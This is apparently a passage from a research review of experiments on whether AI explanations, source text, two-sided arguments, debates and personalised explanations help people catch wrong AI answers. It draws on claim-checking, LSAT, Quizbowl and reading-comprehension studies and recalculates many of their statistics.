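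The theory matches the results perfectly, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld labelled the tasks, which weakens the match as evidence. Two of the five successes are also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed one of them, Feng and Boyd-Graber's Quizbowl experiment, among the studies in which the computer alone did better than the human-computer team. In the other, the 2021 study by González and colleagues, nobody answered the questions unaided, and participants who rejected an answer didn't have to supply a better one. That study shows that evidence helped people spot errors, but not that people and the system together answered more questions correctly.

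### Evidence that makes a wrong answer plausible

González and colleagues examined the wrong answers that people in their study accepted most often, and one researcher sorted these cases by hand. Thirty percent of questions frequently misled people. If that is a share of all 120 questions, it comes to 36 of the 60 questions with wrong answers.

In 60 to 65 percent of these cases, the text made the answer seem plausible without confirming it. For example, one question asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is. The system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37 percent confidence, and showed a sentence that gave his birth name and described him as a Portuguese Catholic priest and Franciscan friar. The correct answer is Saint William of Perth.

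The sentence confirms that Anthony was a religious figure, which suits a question about saints, but it doesn't mention adoption. A user has to notice this omission to catch the error. González and colleagues connect this with psychological research in which people who knew little about a subject often failed to question plausible information.

Participants could have correctly rejected the answer using the confidence figure alone. At 37 percent confidence, accepting it would lose a participant about 4 cents on average under the study's bonus scheme. People who accepted it probably gave more weight to an uninformative sentence than to the system's low confidence.

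Users could have protected themselves from wrong answers by accepting an answer only if the text contained what the question asked for. They would have rejected few correct answers this way, because the researchers had removed correct answers with irrelevant evidence. In a real product, they would reject more.

In another 30 to 35 percent of the cases, the text shared words with the question. For example, when asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, with 60 percent confidence. Its evidence began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League" and then mentioned the American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Anyone who read to the end could see that the right answer was 15.

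This check takes only a few seconds, so effort can't explain why so many people missed the error. They seem to have stopped at the words that matched the question, and the system probably chose its answer because of the same match. A check is much less useful when the person relies on the same clue that led the system to the wrong answer.

According to Fok and Weld, users can conclusively check an answer to a factual question against text from a trusted source. These errors suggest that this is mainly true when the answer is right. People can easily see that a path crosses a wall, but they can mistake a sentence that doesn't support an answer for one that does. This may be why every form of evidence in the 2021 study helped people accept right answers, while only some forms made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

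### When some of the evidence is missing

Even a careful reader can't check an answer if the text needed to check it is missing. In the 2023 claim-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check 163 of the 200 claims. Working from the retrieved paragraphs, ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 80.4 percent of those 163 claims and 67.6 percent of the other 37.

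The second group has only 37 claims, so the standard error of this difference is about 8 points, and chance could explain it. Better retrieval would also have fixed few of the model's mistakes. Of its 44 wrong verdicts, the model reached 32 with complete evidence and 12 without. If it had been as accurate without complete evidence as with it, it would have made about five fewer mistakes.

People also judged claims less accurately when some of the evidence was missing, especially if they had the paragraphs, with or without an explanation. Si and colleagues report this drop for every group except the one that saw only the claims, so the claims with missing evidence probably weren't just harder.

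One false claim in the study was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. Participants saw an explanation that listed nine tours, followed by the correct conclusion that the evidence didn't support the claim. One participant, who had both the explanation and the paragraphs, found only "a couple" of tours in the articles and still judged the claim true. When people with both the explanation and the paragraphs went wrong despite a correct explanation, they had misread the evidence in 38 percent of cases and didn't have enough evidence in 29 percent.

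### Contradictions as a warning

People who see only a model's explanation can't compare it with a source, but they can notice when it contradicts itself. Si and colleagues read participants' reasons for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Participants who saw only the explanation cited self-contradictions in 40.7 percent of these reasons.

One true claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to be "actually agreeing with the claim".

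This group of 16 people correctly rejected only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the 40.7 percent is roughly ten judgements. People who also had the Wikipedia paragraphs relied less on contradictions, giving one as their reason in 15.9 percent of cases and the paragraphs in 63.5 percent.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2025 experiment with questions about odd facts. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves:

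- One answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- Another answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for the lungs.
- The last answered that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned the echidna as another.

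Participants agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 percent when it was consistent (p = 0.002). With no explanation, they agreed with about 73 percent. Each inconsistent explanation contained the facts that refuted its answer, so participants who saw one could have checked the answer without an outside source.

The contradictions arose by accident, so the comparison is also between three questions and nine others. Kim and colleagues compared simple averages here, without adjusting for each question's difficulty, so some of the 13.6-point difference could come from the questions themselves.

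### If newer models contradict themselves less

The contradictions in these studies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are both now old. If a newer model wrote consistent explanations for all its wrong answers, users would lose one of their main warnings. In the study by Si and colleagues, participants agreed with 65 percent of wrong verdicts. If everyone who noticed a contradiction had agreed instead, the figure would have been about 79 percent. This is an upper estimate, since some of them might have found another reason to disagree.

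A better model also makes fewer mistakes, which can reduce the total number of wrong verdicts people accept. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 220 of every 1,000 claims, so if people agreed with 65 percent of its wrong verdicts, they would accept 143. If a model made half as many mistakes, none of them with visible contradictions, people would accept about 87. The total would fall as long as the model made at least 18 percent fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5. But each remaining mistake would be harder to catch, which matters most when a single error does serious harm.

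There is little direct evidence on whether this is happening. To find out, researchers would need to show people explanations from older and newer models for the same questions and compare how many errors people catch with each. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that earlier research on overreliance lacks a formal measure of whether justifications help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With such a measure, researchers could compare models on how well their justifications do this, as well as on accuracy.

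Developers could try to replace the lost warnings by marking where the model is uncertain, but the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) suggests that this can backfire. Marking uncertainty on words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more overall, apparently without helping them detect errors. Marking it on the relations in an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, but didn't make them agree more often.

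### Two experiments with law-school admission questions

Questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, are a harder test of the verifiability argument. Each presents a short argument and several options, and a person can in principle find the right option by reasoning alone. Two experiments with explanations for these questions reached opposite results.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* |
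|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 100 crowdworkers per group | 20 science and engineering students per group |
| Questions per person | 20 | 10, chosen to be difficult |
| AI | RoBERTa, an early language model, right on 65% | ChatGPT-5, right on 60% |
| Explanations | Written by people, for the AI's top one or two options | Written by the model, which had to explain all four options |
| Effect on accuracy | No significant gain over showing confidence | 72.5%, against 48.5% with the prediction alone |

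In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than the AI alone and about 20 percent better, in relative terms, than people without help. Adding an explanation of the AI's choice did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The explanation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

Among participants who mentioned using the explanations on the LSAT questions, only 2 percent reported using them to validate the AI's reasoning, compared with 17 percent when the task was to judge whether a review was positive. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking an LSAT explanation takes more effort. To know whether an argument for an option is sound, a person may have to do most of the reasoning that the question requires, so the explanation saves little effort.

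Cohen and colleagues gave the clearest results in favour of model-written explanations:

| What came with the AI's prediction | All questions answered correctly | AI's answer chosen when it was right | Right answer chosen when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
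| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Most of the 24-point gain came from students accepting correct predictions more often. Six of the ten predictions were correct, so the rise from 62.5 to 89.2 percent on those contributed 16 points, and better results on the wrong predictions contributed the other 8. Accepting every prediction would have scored 60 percent, so the students did not simply become more compliant.

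The last column of the table shows what Cohen and colleagues call error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants both rejected and replaced with the right option. Someone who rejected a wrong answer but then chose another wrong one counts as a failure, although they would have counted as catching the error in an accept-or-reject study. Students with model-written explanations recovered from 47.5 percent of the wrong predictions, but they may have accepted far fewer than the other 52.5 percent.

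These recovery rates come from 80 judgements per group, of which 38 were successful with ChatGPT-5's explanations and 22 with the prediction alone. If the judgements are independent, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error in at least one of them. It doesn't compare individual groups on recovery, but on accuracy the advantage of the model-written explanations over each of the other groups is well supported (p < 0.001).

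### Why the results might differ

The content of the explanations is a likely reason. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the earlier study, and these raised accuracy by only 7 points over showing the prediction alone, a difference they don't report as significant. The same explanations therefore had little effect in either experiment, even though one tested crowdworkers and the other tested students.

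For the earlier study, one of the researchers condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers. The book didn't explain the wrong options, so the researcher wrote an argument for each one in the same tone and at a similar length. As a result, people who read the explanation for a wrong option saw a competent defence of it. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should inform people rather than convince them.

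Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to describe what each option said and how it related to the argument. They showed participants the unedited replies, so participants apparently saw all four descriptions and could compare them.

Fok and Weld had predicted that this kind of difference would matter. In another version of their maze, the AI has to say which of three exits is closest. They expected that drawing only the path to the chosen exit wouldn't help, because a person can't tell from one path whether another is shorter, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. An LSAT question also requires comparing options, so a good argument for one of them doesn't settle it. But explaining the top two options didn't help in the earlier study either, so the number of options explained can't be the whole reason.

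The comparison groups also differed. The confidence figures in the earlier study were useful enough for people to outperform the AI. In the later study, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw these probabilities did no better than people who saw only the prediction. The later explanations were therefore compared with a much weaker baseline. Cohen and colleagues had no unaided group for the LSAT questions, so it is unclear whether students with explanations did better than they would have alone.

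Language may also have affected the results. The students were recruited through university mailing lists and paid in Israeli shekels, so many were probably reading in a second language. The study required sufficient English but didn't test it. A short restatement of each option could have helped these students understand the questions, whether or not it helped them check the AI.

The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. With a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20 participants chose the AI's answer 84.2 percent of the time when it was right, but recovered from only 16.2 percent of its mistakes. Their overall accuracy was no better than with the prediction alone. In a separate experiment, 27 people saw the prediction first and an explanation afterwards. Their accuracy barely changed, from 49.8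 percent before the explanation to 48.8 percent after, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The puzzles and the LSAT questions were tested with different models, so the contrast between them could have several causes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written explanation directly with a written argument, but to check one against a picture, they have to translate it back into shapes and positions. If so, checking the explanation may take nearly as much effort as solving the puzzle.

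## Two-sided arguments and other attempts to reduce false accepts

A user who reads only a model's case for its own answer sees no argument against it. Researchers have therefore tried showing the opposing case, adding the source text, staging debates, supplying missing facts and choosing explanations for each person. In the experiments whose results can be separated by whether the model was right, arguments for both sides made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In a 2023 experiment, a second passage with the missing facts reduced false accepts and left false rejects almost unchanged.

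### A case for and a case against

In their 2023 claim-checking experiment, Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false. One group of 16 people saw these two arguments side by side, with no overall verdict. Such a contrastive explanation should reduce overreliance because people have to compare the reasons rather than adopt the model's conclusion.

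The table splits the claims by whether the model's ordinary, one-sided explanation gave the right verdict. d′ measures how well people's judgements separated the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. A negative c means their judgements tended to match the model's verdicts, whether or not they had seen them.

| What people saw | Correct when the one-sided explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong | Sensitivity d′ (calculated) | Acceptance bias c (calculated) |
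|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Ten paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two arguments raised accuracy by 21 points when the model was wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it by 14 points when the model was right (p = 0.008). Sensitivity barely changed, so the opposing argument made people rely less on the model but didn't help them tell when it was right.

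For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre won four World Series with the New York Yankees and ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. The argument for the claim cited Wikipedia and repeated the third-place ranking, which the model had made up. The argument against it also cited Wikipedia and gave the same number of wins, but gave his correct rank, fifth. Readers who saw only the two arguments couldn't tell which one reported Wikipedia accurately, and some participants chose the wrong one.

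Of the reasons participants gave for their decisions, 41.8 percent were that one side was more convincing and 26.9 percent were that both sides had reached the same answer. The two sides sometimes agreed because GPT-3.5 failed to argue the side it was given. Its weak arguments could also be easy to spot. For example, to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, it counted proposed missions as visits and treated the planet's having 14 moons as contradicting the claim.

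With GPT-3.5 right 78 percent of the time, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of

one-sided: 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.35 = 0.76

both sides: 0.78 × 0.73 + 0.22 × 0.56 = 0.69

The one-sided figure is slightly above the 74 percent that Si and colleagues measured, probably because participants saw different samples of claims. If the model is right with probability a, the two methods break even when

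0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) = 0.73a + 0.56(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.60. Above that point, people judge more claims correctly with the one-sided explanation. If the same rates held for a model that was right 95 percent of the time, showing both sides would prevent about 10 mistakes per 1,000 claims where the model was wrong and cause 133 where it was right. That would be worthwhile only if following a wrong verdict was about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

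### The explanation together with its source

Another group in the same experiment saw both the one-sided explanation and the ten Wikipedia paragraphs behind it, with citations linking the two. In principle, they could have taken a quick answer from the explanation and checked it against the paragraphs.

When the explanation was wrong, this group judged 43 percent of claims correctly, compared with 54 percent for people who had only the paragraphs. The group also saved no time, spending 2.7 minutes per claim compared with 2.5 for those with only the paragraphs.

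With 16 people in each group, no difference between the combination and either of its parts was statistically significant. Based on the published spreads, the 11-point drop has a standard error of about 8 points. According to the paper's introduction, the combination significantly reduced overreliance, but its 8-point advantage over the explanation alone had p = 0.15 in the paper's own test.

People did read the paragraphs, judging by the time they took, and most said they based their decisions on them. But they had already learned from the explanation what the paragraphs were supposed to show. Its citations led to the text the model had used, while any sentence the model had overlooked or misread was somewhere in the remaining 1,900 words. Consistent with this account, people who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs had about the same calculated sensitivity as people who saw only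 the paragraphs, but they were more biased towards the model's verdict.

Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and only the paragraphs when it is likely to be wrong. The system would have to detect its own probable mistakes.

### Debates about stories

Neither of the two arguments about Joe Torre could include a rebuttal of the other. Debate allows rebuttals, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this might help because the debater with the right answer has an advantage if refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

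The early experiments found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and questions with one right and one wrong option. Fourteen professional writers each argued for an assigned option in up to 500 characters and chose one to three quotations to support it. They earned a bonus whenever a reader picked their option, five times as large if the option was wrong.

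The 194 readers had 90 seconds with the story. Their accuracy varied slightly with the way the researchers had chosen the wrong option:

- story only: 63 to 70 percent
- story and quotations for both options: 72 to 74 percent
- story, quotations and arguments for both options: 68 to 72 percent

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. In a later survey, 21 of 91 readers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

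In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to rebut the earlier arguments and tested whether this helped readers. Sixteen selected readers had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. With the story and quotations, they chose the right option 74.8 percent of the time and the wrong one 17.5 percent. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they chose the right option 72.2 percent of the time and the wrong one 20.7 percent. When the researchers increased the penalty for mistakes, readers abstained more often and chose the wrong option about 13 percent of the time with or without arguments. The arguments had no significant effect at either penalty level.

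Later experiments used stories from the same collection but got positive results. Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, take turns as debaters and judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo for both debaters and recruited 21 human judges. Both studies compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

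| | Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds, or up to five minutes | Only the debaters' quotations | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Turns | One, then two | 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Quotations | Real extracts, with or without the arguments | Marked as exact by the software | Checked by the software |
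| Accuracy with debate | No better than with quotations alone | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy with one adviser | Not tested | 74% | 78% |
| Accuracy with no help | Not tested without the story | Not tested | 60% |

The number of turns probably didn't make the difference. Rebuttals did not help readers in the 2022 study, and in the study by Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. When language models acted as judges, their accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates.

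Quotations matter more because a judge who can't read the story has no other protection against a debater who makes up a plot, so Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. When they varied what model judges saw, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. Of 16 human judges who gave feedback, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations.

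The 2022 experiments tested the effect of adding arguments when readers already had the story and quotations for both options, whereas the later experiments compared debate with a single adviser or no help, without access to the story. A single adviser with the wrong answer can leave out the quotation that would expose it, while in a debate the opponent supplies that quotation. Michael and colleagues found that failure to extract such evidence contributed to 52 percent of judges' mistakes with one adviser. The positive results for debate may therefore come mainly from well-chosen evidence for both answers, which readers in 2022 had even without arguments, but neither later study tested the quotations alone.

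The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the study by Michael and colleagues, six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and the single-adviser sessions began months after the debates. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with one adviser, partly because the model argued poorly for wrong answers.

### Debates about health and science

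*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, because people asking about a short story less often have an opinion to defend. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, either debated a copy of itself or acted as a single adviser assigned to one side at random. Each session took about 11 minutes. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debates and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after sessions with one adviser.

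The published results also make it possible to separate sessions where the adviser was right from those where it was wrong:

| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% (calculated) |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% (calculated) |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

With one adviser, people ended up on its side in 63 percent of the sessions where it was wrong. After debates, they were wrong only 30 percent of the time. But they were right more often with an adviser that argued for the right answer than with a debate. If an adviser is right with probability a and people's behaviour stays the same, debate gives higher accuracy only when

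0.70 > 0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

which means when a is below about 0.70. Rahman and colleagues gave their adviser a 50 percent chance of being right, to make the comparison with a debate between a right and a wrong answer fair. For a model that is usually right, the main value of debate would be in preventing the rare but serious mistake.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on claims about little-known science and technology. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged one claim before and after the debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). With one adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

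The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the 9-point gap in final accuracy a standard error of nearly 8 points. The results support a rise within the debate group reasonably well, but they don't establish an advantage over a single adviser. After the debate, people were still wrong about 42 percent of the time.

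Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each group's votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. Voting requires several people to read every debate, so it isn't available to someone using a chatbot alone.

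### Supplying the missing passage

Goyal and colleagues gave people more facts instead of arguments. Their 2023 experiment used questions that could be answered only by combining two passages. Some people saw only the passage that contained the system's answer, and others saw both.

| What people read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
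| One passage | 89% | 61% | 0.95 |
| One passage and the missing one | 88% | 47% | 1.25 |

Unlike the opposing argument in the claim-checking experiment, the missing passage made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, partly because most of the answers were right, and the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The passage also raised people's average confidence when they were mistaken, from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale.

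Goyal and colleagues took the second passage from a dataset that identifies the necessary text. A real system would have to find that text and would sometimes fail, so the researchers gave another group a mixture of useful passages and related but unhelpful ones. With an unhelpful passage, people accepted 74 percent of right answers, compared with 93 percent with a useful one. They still accepted 60 percent of wrong answers, about as many as people with no second passage.

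A poor search can therefore do more harm than no search. In the mixed group, people judged 78 percent of answers correctly with a useful passage and 65 percent with an unhelpful one. If a share g of the added passages is useful, adding them beats the 73 percent for a single passage when

0.78g + 0.65(1 − g) > 0.73

or when g is above about 0.62. The figures behind this threshold come from small groups, so it is only a rough guide.

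### Choosing explanations for each person

Because people differ in which explanations help them, Feng and Boyd-Graber built a system in 2022 that chooses which ones to show. They tested it on Quizbowl, the trivia game from their earlier study. Players always saw the computer's best guess. The system could add the computer's other guesses with confidence scores, similar past questions, highlighted words, or advice on whether to answer now. These options allowed 20 combinations.

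For each new question, the system worked as follows:

1. It predicted how well the player would score with each combination, based on the question, the computer's confidence and the player's past results.
2. It added a margin to each prediction, larger for combinations it had tried less in similar situations.
3. It showed the combination with the highest total and used the player's result to improve later predictions.

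The margin makes the system occasionally try unfamiliar combinations, so it doesn't settle too early on one that merely started well. The score rewarded speed as well as accuracy, with a right answer worth 0.3 points halfway through a question and only 0.05 at the end.

Twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each, and 20 experts played a tournament with 144 new questions. The experts did better with selected explanations than with all of them, none of them, random combinations or the best fixed set from the earlier Quizbowl study. All forms of help improved the crowdworkers' scores, but only the crowdworkers who saw selected explanations did about as well as the computer playing alone.

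As in the earlier study, players could have done this by copying the computer's guesses. The selection system learned from points won, so it would favour an explanation that made players trust a strong computer more. To reduce false accepts, it would need a score that penalises them heavily and feedback on which answers were wrong. A trivia game provides that feedback after every question, but it is usually unavailable to a chatbot.
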